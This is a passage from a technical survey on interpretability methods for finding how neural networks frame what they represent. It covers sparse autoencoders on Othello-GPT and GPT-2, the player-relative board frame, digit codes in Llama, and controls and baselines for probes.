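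The assumption that few features are active at once also fits Othello poorly. Late in a game there are about 60 discs, so a code with one feature per disc needs about 60 active features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the number of active features in the upper MLP layers of a small Othello network sometimes approached 128, the width of its residual stream. A comparable analysis of a language model's 512-dimensional layer typically needed 10 to 20. The penalty is then lower if discs are merged into arrangements. For example, four perpendicular disc directions incur a penalty of 4λ as separate features and 2λ as one combined feature.

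In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features. They chose versions with similar numbers of active features, between 184 and 260 on average. Reconstruction F1, this time with labels relative to the player, still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the design of the autoencoder strongly affects how much of the board people can read from its features. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because five of the autoencoders came from the earlier study and were trained on activations with a different scale.

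They also tried detecting illegal moves, which doesn't require naming any features. An illegal move tends to change the network's activations less than a legal one, so a small change suggests that a move is illegal. Given one legal and one illegal move, comparing the changes in raw activations identified the illegal one 68% of the time. Using features from the best autoencoder, a type called Gated, raised this to about 75%. Only some of the eight autoencoder types did better than the raw activations, and finding out which ones required labelled examples of illegal moves.

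### Different sizes, different features

In 2025, several studies challenged the idea that autoencoders find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues asked whether the features are complete (none are missing) and atomic (none break down into simpler ones). They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

One experiment tested whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete by inserting features from a larger one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information, while others improved it by adding information the smaller one lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

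Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder represented each direction as a sum of about four from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and German. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a feature from the larger autoencoder may contain more than the parts found. The researchers advise choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

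This advice is incomplete for a researcher looking for the network's frame. The size of the autoencoder affects whether "blue" or "blue square" appears, and these are different categories. Size is a property of the tool, so we can't use it to determine which category the network uses.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the autoencoders' size fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the feature (eᵢ) and between those that write it (dᵢ). Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Those with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M,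 a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the features that were not shared across seeds had clear interpretations, so a feature that makes sense to people may still be an artifact of one training run. Autoencoders trained with the activity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Agreement fell with more features and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

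Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

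The unstable features also seemed to occupy roughly the same part of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders learn the same subspace but different axes within it. This change of frame is harmless for a linear probe, but it is a central problem for anyone who wants to name the axes, because each run produces a different set of categories for the same information.

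This defence does not cancel the earlier result. GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had 16,384 features, and the test for a match compared only the writing directions. The shared subspace is also so large that a random direction would already lie mostly inside it, since the unstable features fill about 60% of the space by one measure of effective dimension. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

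Researchers have also tried to make the runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and used the ones that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new autoencoder, which was more stable and explained about as much variance as usual. They describe other remedies from 2025, such as tying features to typical examples in the data or forcing them into an order of importance. Two runs that share such a constraint may agree only because of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the network.

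### Each design assumes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why different sparse autoencoder designs find different features. The feature ReLU(e · x + c) is active on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK features compete with one another, which allows more flexible boundaries, but every input gets the same number of active features. TopK therefore suits concepts that all vary along the same number of dimensions.

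Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters of points far from the origin, where a line could separate them, and others close to it, where no line could. Ordinary autoencoders isolated an outer cluster with an F1 of 1, but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. In a second test, five concepts had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK reproduced a concept well only when k was larger than its number of dimensions.

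Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose features respond to the distance between the activation and a learned point. It isolated both kinds of cluster with an F1 of 1. On small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, its best features also matched parts of speech perfectly. But SpaDE assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another, and they do not claim that it is best in general. When Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, the Gated design detected illegal moves better than SpaDE did.

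A sparse autoencoder can also turn one frame into another. Take the digit circle from the earlier worked example, where digit d has an angle of 36° × d. The feature

ReLU(cos(36°(d − k)) − 0.81)

is active only when the digit is k, because cos 36° is just under 0.81. Ten such features, suitably scaled, reproduce the circle with one active feature of strength 1 per digit. Four features pointing along the two axes in both directions would also reproduce it, but their strengths add up to 1.26 on average, so the penalty prefers the ten. The result looks like ten unrelated categories, although the network stores an angle. The circle appears only when someone examines the features together, as Engels and colleagues did in 2024 when they found a group of GPT-2 features that trace out a cycle of weekdays.

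### The assumptions that remain

Each method in this section hands some decisions from the experimenter to the data and keeps others.

| Method | Left to the data | Still chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | How to read the categories from the activations | The categories |
| Comparison of two schemes | Which of the two fits better | Both schemes, and a probe that may favour one |
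| Latent subclass learning | How to divide the "yes" examples | The yes/no question, the maximum number of classes and the pressure to use them evenly |
| Clustering | Which examples belong together | The measure of similarity, the number of clusters and the rule of one cluster per example |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features exist and which are active together | The number of features, the strength of the sparsity and the shape of region a feature can detect |

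A category is better supported when methods with different assumptions find it. Two autoencoders with different seeds both assume sparsity, so a feature that appears in both could still be a product of the sparsity penalty. The player-relative frame in Othello has broader support, from autoencoders trained without labels, comparisons of supervised probes trained on player-relative and black/white labels, and edits to the activations that changed the network's moves.

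## Clues to the model's frame in errors, neurons and geometry

Neel Nanda found the player-relative frame in Othello-GPT before training a probe or an autoencoder on it. He started from a neuron with an odd firing pattern. Researchers have also found candidate frames by studying a model's mistakes, the rules of its task, and the shapes its activations form. Researchers can use these clues to choose which labels to try, but each can mislead.

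### Wrong sums with most digits right

Levy and Geva built their circular digit probe after looking at how Llama 3 8B gets sums wrong. They gave the model 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For example, given 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, and often not the last one.

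If the model added noisy magnitudes, its errors should form a bell curve around the right answer. The results fit better with the model storing each digit separately, which would also protect it against noise. A 1% error turns a stored value of 120 into about 121, but a 1% error in each separate digit is too small to change any of them.

Levy and Geva found a similar clue when they asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. Noisy magnitudes can't easily explain this. Normally distributed noise of constant size would need a standard deviation of about 165 in the difference between the two numbers to cause errors on 8% of the hundreds pairs. The units pairs differ by only 3.7 on average, so with the same noise the model would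 be right on about 51% of them.

The errors don't show what kind of digit code the model uses. In the code Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 fix the last digit. If the model read those waves correctly but misread the wave with period 100, its answer would also be off by a multiple of 10.

The errors in addition could also arise late in the network. Llama 3 writes any number up to 999 as one token, so it doesn't produce these answers digit by digit. But if the output vectors for 823 and 833 are similar because the numbers share digits, noise from any source could turn one answer into the other. The pattern of errors would then reflect the frame of the output layer rather than the one in which the model adds. This explanation works less well for the comparisons, where the model only had to repeat one of two numbers in the prompt.

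Researchers can study errors without access to a model's activations. Levy and Geva found that GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released, was also mostly off by multiples of 10 when it made mistakes adding 15 numbers.

### A neuron that fired on alternate moves

Nanda doubted from the start that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he explains that he expected networks to store simple features as directions, and thought the original nonlinear probe might be computing the board from such features. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had also predicted that the probe was working on a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, thought the representation was nonlinear.

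This expectation didn't specify which features to look for, so Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a copy that differed only in the last move. The change made one legal move, C0 in his notation, illegal. He then copied activations from the original game into the altered one, a few at a time, to see which would make the network favour C0 again. Copying the activation of neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the effect.

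To find out what this neuron detected, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and collected the 30 moves, out of 3,000, that activated the neuron most. In some of these positions D1 was black and E2 was white, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game the neuron fired on alternate moves, but these were odd moves in some games and even moves in others. Nanda therefore reversed the colours on every other move and averaged the boards again. Now D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 a disc of the player to move.

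The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a player who moves to C0 in such a position traps the disc on D1. The neuron seemed to detect one way that C0 can be a legal move, whichever player's turn it was. Nanda guessed that the linear probes had failed because they tested for fixed colours in a network that swapped the colours' roles every turn.

Nanda tested this idea by keeping the labels "black" and "white" but training one probe on odd moves and another on even moves. As expected from the sign-flip example, both probes were nearly perfect and found almost exactly opposite directions. Because the labels had not changed, he could not have built the relative frame into them. He first thought of the relative categories as "next player" and "previous player", and credits Olah with the simpler "mine" and "yours".

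The neuron alone would have been weak evidence. Nanda picked it from more than 16,000 because of its effect on one square in one altered game. The moves that activate a neuron most strongly can also give a false impression of what it does. When Nanda later plotted its activity across many positions, nearly all the positions that activated it strongly had the diagonal pattern, but so did many where its activation was negative. The neuron also slightly raised the score for playing on D1, which is illegal if a disc is already there. So his description of the neuron was incomplete, although the probe results across the whole board supported the frame it suggested.

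One clue misled Nanda for a while because he was using a flawed probe to interpret neurons. Several neurons in layer 4 seemed to compute whether particular squares were empty, because their outputs lined up with the directions of his "empty" probe. This was strange, because a square is empty until someone plays on it, so the network can work that out in its first layer. He then found that the outputs lined up even better with the directions that the final layer uses to score moves on those squares, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. The "empty" probe had probably learned these directions too, since a move that the network favours must be on an empty square.

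### Attention heads that follow one player

Before he found the neuron, Nanda had noticed that some attention heads attended only to earlier moves with the same parity as the current one, but he didn't recognise this as a clue to the relative frame. These heads were among the alternating heads that Nanda and colleagues later described. Of the eight heads in the first layer, two attended to the moves of the player whose turn it was and three to the opponent's.

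A network could use such heads without storing "mine" and "yours". The heads identify which player placed each disc, but the disc may have been flipped several times since. The network could also combine a head's output with whose turn it is to work out which discs black had placed. The heads show that some early steps separate the moves by player in relative terms, but the probes and edits were needed to show that the finished board uses the same frame.

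### One rule for both players

The rules of Othello could have suggested the relative frame without any look inside the network. As in the sign-flip example, let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let y be the list of all the squares, with +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. If L(y, t) is the set of legal moves, then swapping the colours and the turn leaves it unchanged:

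L(−y, −t) = L(y, t).

When white is to move, we can apply this swap to turn the position into one where black is to move. Either way, the result is

L(y, t) = L(ty, 1).

The list ty is the relative board, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". It contains everything needed to find the legal moves, so the network can find them without separately representing whose turn it is. A relative code also avoids duplication, because a single neuron, such as number 1393, can work for both players. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

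This argument shows that the relative board is sufficient and efficient, but training does not always find the most efficient solution. A network with spare capacity could instead store colours and learn the rule twice.

Another symmetry of Othello shows how the argument can fail. Rotating the board by 90 degrees rotates the legal moves with it, so a network could turn every position to a standard orientation, apply one rule there and turn the answer back. Othello-GPT does not seem to do this, since linear probes read its board with fixed directions for each square, and neuron 1393 responds to three particular squares. It may not use rotation because converting the answer back would take extra computation, whereas swapping the colours leaves the list of legal squares unchanged.

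Nanda and colleagues call the relative code "sensible" only "in hindsight", but the argument is still useful for choosing labels with little effort. By the same reasoning, agent-relative labels are worth trying in the grid tasks that Arghal and colleagues studied, though the network may not use that frame.

### Circles and arches in the activations

Researchers can also look for a frame in how the activations are arranged. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotting the vectors along the top two can reveal a line, a circle or separate clusters. For numbers, Fourier analysis measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each period as the number increases, and a peak at period 10 suggests a code for the last digit.

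Levy and Geva plotted Llama 3's activations for the numbers 0 to 999 at layer 2. They saw two half-circles, one for all the numbers and one for the numbers below 100, with values increasing clockwise along each. They took this as a sign that the model represents digits on circles.

The plot doesn't establish this, because 9 sits next to 0 on a digit circle, while the ends of a half-circle are far apart. When points change gradually along a curved path through many dimensions and only near neighbours are alike, their top two principal components often form an arch. A curved scale of magnitudes could therefore produce the same plot. Levy and Geva found a circular pattern at layer 5 when they averaged the numbers in ten groups by tens digit, but they had to choose decimal digits as the groups before they could see it.

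Fourier peaks can also mislead. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in embeddings from which no linear probe could recover the corresponding remainders. PCA can miss a frame if the property varies less than others do, as the agent's location did in the navigation network that Muryy and colleagues studied.

### Fitting several shapes and comparing them

Instead of judging a plot by eye, researchers can fit several candidate shapes to the same activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each shape by the distances it would put between labelled examples. If y is a date, scaled from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, then these two days are a distance of 1 apart on a line but almost 0 apart on a circle. The method looks for a linear map W into three dimensions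 that reproduces the distances d for the chosen shape, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over pairs of activations. The score, called stress, is the squared error in the distances between held-out examples, divided by the sum of their squared ideal distances. Lower stress means a better fit.

Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes, including lines, logarithmic lines, circles, half-circles and clusters, at every layer of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt described when three people did something, and the model had to choose one of them, such as the person born first. Different kinds of time gave different shapes, and these were largely the same across models. The shape also changed when only the question at the end of the prompt changed, so a frame found with one question may be wrong for another.

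The researchers warn that several shapes often have almost the same stress. They use repeated cross-validation and significance tests, and prefer a shape only if it differs significantly from all the others. These ties may arise because the map W is fitted to the labels. If a model gives each month its own independent direction, a linear map can put the months on a line or around a circle, and both shapes will fit new dates about equally well. The model's code is then neither a line nor a circle, so low stress is evidence for a shape only if the competing shapes have clearly higher stress.

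In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) relied slightly more on the data. They studied two-digit additions and multiplications in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and read the activations at the equals sign. For each quantity, such as a carry or a digit of the answer, they averaged the activations for each value and used a Fourier analysis of the averages to find candidate periods. They then compared six shapes with a smooth curve that had no waves. They accepted a shape only if the data were at least about 150 times as probable under it as under the curve.

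In all 338 comparisons with strong support, the best shape was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value. This broadly agrees with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted. But the method can only choose from its list of shapes, and Kumar and colleagues say it does not discover new ones.

### Shapes that belong to another quantity

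A shape can fit the activations well even if it reflects a different quantity from the one in the labels. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 = 391 depends only on the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21. If the model's activations form a pattern based on that product, sorting them by the last digit of the answer can also produce a pattern.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this by removing the directions of a preselected list of related quantities and fitting the shape again. They called a shape "owned" if its advantage over the smooth curve grew after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise. They classified 81% of 1,330 cases as inherited, where a case is one quantity in one model, task and layer, with one way of preparing the activations.

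This figure overstates the problem because the rule is strict. A product such as 3 × 7 determines the last digit, so the average activation for each last digit is a mixture of the averages for different products. Removing the directions for the product therefore also removes those for the digit, and the test must classify the digit's shape as "inherited" even if later layers use the digit itself. Edits along owned and inherited shapes changed the model's output about equally often. The test is therefore better at showing that a shape has another possible source than at showing that the model does not use a quantity.

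The shape of a model's representations may also not match the steps of its calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though a circle of months suggests that a model counts forward by moving around it. A probe for a month's angle on the circle could succeed on such a model while the model calculates with ordinary numbers.

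### Rules extracted from neurons

Nanda interpreted neuron 1393 by hand. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated this step with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a value from a series of yes/no questions, such as "is D1 theirs?", and each path through it can be written as a rule. The researchers fitted a tree to every neuron, using 6,000 games and at most four questions per path. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

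The rules also predicted the effects of switching neurons off. For each square, the researchers chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The rules therefore pick out neurons with the predicted kind of effect, although other parts of the network were usually enough to identify the move as legal.

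However, Singh and colleagues had built the relative frame into the trees' inputs, so the trees did not discover it. Each tree could split on whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which move came last, and which discs had just flipped. Another version used activations measured along probe directions as inputs and gave similar results, but those directions also came from relative labels. The study reports no trees with black and white as inputs.

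The choice of inputs probably matters a great deal. Suppose a neuron is fully active when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, and is otherwise off. Three questions about the relative board predict it perfectly. A tree given only the colours can detect that D1 and E2 hold discs of different colours, but in half of those positions the wrong player is to move. Its R² can't exceed 0.5, so the neuron would fail the 0.7 cutoff. The tree could infer whose turn it is from the colour of the last disc played, but four questions are rarely enough to find that disc.

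Adding whose turn it is as an input to the tree would help, but each path would then need an extra split. A fair comparison would include the turn as an input to both sets of trees and measure how many splits they need for the same accuracy. If the relative trees were consistently smaller, the neurons would provide evidence for the relative frame. As it stands, the study shows that many neurons follow short rules in a frame researchers already knew.

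### Automating the proposal itself

Much of the recent work on automation also starts from variables that people have chosen. In this approach, called causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple model of the computation, such as "the network stores the colour of each disc and then finds the legal moves". They then patch in the activations thought to hold a variable and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. *PLOT* (2026) speeds up the search for where a network stores a variable, but someone has to name the variable first.

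*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the failures of such a test to improve the hypothesis. The method separates the inputs on which the hypothesis works well from those on which it doesn't, and looks for what distinguishes the two groups. In Othello, a researcher who assumed that the model represents discs by colour might find that copying a "black disc" between two positions works when the same player is to move in both, but fails otherwise. That split would suggest that the missing variable is whose turn it is. The paper's own examples include a toy logic task, where repeating the procedure recovered the whole hypothesis from scratch. Someone still has to recognise what the inputs in each group have in common, which is easier in a toy task than in a language model.

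*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) aims to remove the initial proposal as well. It proves that an existing algorithm can recover a simpler causal model from a detailed system, provided many of the system's parts do similar work, so that a few hidden factors can summarise them. It contributes a theorem, not a new tool for language models. Even where its assumptions hold, the algorithm returns unnamed factors, so a person would still have to work out that one of them means "mine" and not "black".

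## Testing a proposed frame without putting the answer into the probe

Errors, neurons, task rules and plots can each suggest several frames for the same property, and training a probe on each frame takes little compute. But a researcher who tries enough frames and probe designs will find a combination that scores well by luck. A probe designed around a frame may also impose the structure it appears to reveal. For example, a circular probe outputs an angle for any activations, even random ones.

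### How many frames, and how equal

Suppose a researcher tries 20 frames that have nothing to do with the network, each with a yes/no label that a probe can only guess. On 200 test examples, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the 20 results are independent, the best one will average about 57%, which looks like a weak signal to anyone who sees only that result. To avoid this, the researcher can choose a frame on one set of held-out examples, score it once on another, and report how many frames were tried. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used a similar procedure to compare directions in activation space in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They picked the best direction on one held-out set and accepted its advantage only if it was at least 10% on a second, under rules they had fixed in advance.

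Fresh examples rule out a lucky fit, but the comparison between frames can still be unfair. The probes for each frame should have equal capacity and use the same activations and the same number of training examples. This is easy in Othello, where both sets of labels have three categories per square. For numbers, a probe for the value has one output and a probe for digits has ten per place, so the digit probe could score higher just because it has more weights. Kadlčík and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their sinusoidal and binary probes the same design.

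Some frames are also easier to probe for reasons unrelated to the network. For example, the agent's position relative to itself is always (0, 0), so a probe would predict it perfectly on any network. Each frame therefore needs its own baseline.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent.

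| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe could memorise almost any tags, but it beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

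The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may simply be easier to identify from the first layer.

This explanation points to a weakness of the method, because the score on random tags then depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same problem appears in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random tags. Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the best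 strategy is a lookup table, which can't handle such words in real tagging.

Random labels test only for memorising, so a selective probe may still rely on a simpler cue that correlates with the real labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers beat this control. The average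 margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same approach would provide a control for frames. In Othello, changing from absolute to relative labels means swapping black and white on every even move. A control frame could instead swap them on a random half of the 60 move numbers. It would have the same three categories and need a probe of the same size. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", a linear probe should do about as badly on the control labels as on black and white. If the probe did well on them, the success of the relative labels would not be evidence that the network keeps track of whose turn it is.

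### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a hundred examples and the other a million. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits.

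Bob also needs the probe. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where K is the number of categories, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

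Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the other 900 take about 13 bits, for a total of about 113. Suppose that in another frame the first 100 labels also take one bit each, but the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 and reaches 0.99 for the last 500. The total is then about 402 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

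Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of ten probe settings, but never a shorter description length.

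Description length can distinguish two frames even when a large enough probe eventually learns the labels from both, which mutual information can't do. In the sign-flip example, a nonlinear probe has to learn to combine the disc's owner with the turn before it can predict colours, so the labels "black" and "white" should need a longer code than the owner labels. Description length depends on the type of probe, as V-information does, and also on how the probe learns. Neither measure can show that the network uses the property.

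### New values, untrained networks and new contexts

Testing a probe on values that were absent from its training data, and not just on new examples, shows whether it has only memorised a lookup table. A probe that has memorised random tags for words, for instance, can only guess the tag of a new word. But this test doesn't remove structure that the researcher built into the probe, so Kadlčík and colleagues also needed their tests on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

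Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's score comes from the inputs and the architecture. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones. The probe's accuracy at predicting parts of speech from the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Most of the accuracy therefore didn't depend on what ELMo had learned about combining words.

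Testing a probe in a new context can remove cues that work only in the old one. Garg examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-2. When the statements compared two numbers, a classifier that saw only the text was right 97% to 99% of the time. After training on these comparisons, the text classifier got 49% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes got 97%. The wording of the comparisons therefore can't explain the probes' accuracy on translations.

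Failures to transfer can reveal a frame mismatch. A probe for the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, was right about only 7% of the statements that one number is smaller, where guessing would get about half right. It had probably learned something like "the first number is larger", which makes a statement true in the first dataset and false in the second. Reversing its output would give 93% accuracy, just as reversing a probe for black discs makes it work on the other player's turns. The same test gave 55% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

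### Floor, ceiling and headroom

These controls still don't show what a score of, say, 0.6 means. Garg's single-author preprint of October 2026 proposes comparing each score with two reference points. Let T be the property, I the full input to the network, and O a set of simple facts about that input, such as the length of a name. The floor is the best R² that anyone could get from O alone, and the ceiling is the best R² from I:

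floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the probe's share of it is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a ceiling of 0.8, an R² of 0.6 recovers 71% of the headroom between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.1, but none if the floor is 0.6. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

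When there is little headroom between the floor and the ceiling, even a perfect representation can't raise the score much above the floor. Headroom can be small because the floor is high, as it would be in a dataset of Othello openings, where few discs have flipped and a list of who played where gives most of the board. It can also be small because the ceiling is low, for example if nothing in an agent's input reveals where a key is.

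The floor depends on which facts count as simple, and there is no neutral way to choose them. Garg advises researchers to choose them before looking at probe scores, and to report several floors if no single choice is obvious.

### The Othello board without flips

Garg applied this to Li and colleagues' original Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games and eight positions from each. The three sets of simple inputs each added to the one before, and none involved calculating which discs had flipped.

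| Simple inputs | Floor, absolute labels (%) | Floor, relative labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 62 | 62 |
| Also which of the last four moves were there, and how far away the last move was | 66 | 66 |
| Also who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago | 80 | 81 |

The first floor agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by always choosing the most common state. The third set describes the board as it would be if discs never changed colour, so only information about flips can raise a score above the one this set gives. The ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board.

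| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Share of headroom above the third floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Absolute | 74.5 | −30 |
| Nonlinear | Absolute | 89.2 | 45 |
| Linear | Relative | 98.6 | 92 |
| Nonlinear | Relative | 98.5 | 92 |

With black and white labels, the linear probe did worse than models given only disc placement. A linear model given those facts scored 76%, which is higher than the probe. The floor in the table is a slightly unfair comparison because it comes from decision trees, which can combine inputs in ways a linear probe can't. The probe's low score fits the earlier sign that such a probe finds the discs but learns almost nothing about their colours.

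The floor alone would not have exposed the frame mismatch, because a floor helps prevent overinterpreting a high score but not a low one. A researcher with only the absolute labels could have read the negative share as a sign that the network ignored flips, which the relative labels show is false.

Predicting the labels from placement gives a barely higher floor for the relative frame, so that frame's 24-point advantage with a linear probe must come from how the network stores the board. The 92% share is still approximate, because adding a rule of thumb for flips to the simple inputs would raise the floor and lower the share.

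Garg's nonlinear probe scored 89.2% on absolute labels, more than nine points below the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023, while his linear probe on relative labels scored only one point below the 2023 peak. Garg's scores are probably lower because his probes had less training data, about 4,700 positions for each square compared with 3.5 million games in 2023. He describes his accuracies as lower bounds. We would expect the shortage of data to affect the nonlinear probe more if that probe has to learn the conversion from owners to colours. Scoring both kinds of labels at several training sizes would test this explanation, since the two studies also differ in other details.

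### Latitude and longitude

The opposite error is to assume that a model uses a human frame because a probe predicts well in that frame. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations at the last token of each name. Garg calculated a baseline for these probes from spelling alone, using counts of every sequence of two to four characters in each name. The table gives R² for the baseline and the published probes.

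| Places | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, perhaps because names reflect a region's language and some American names include the state. But the world and United States probes close 63% to 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score of 1, so the model adds information about location beyond spelling.

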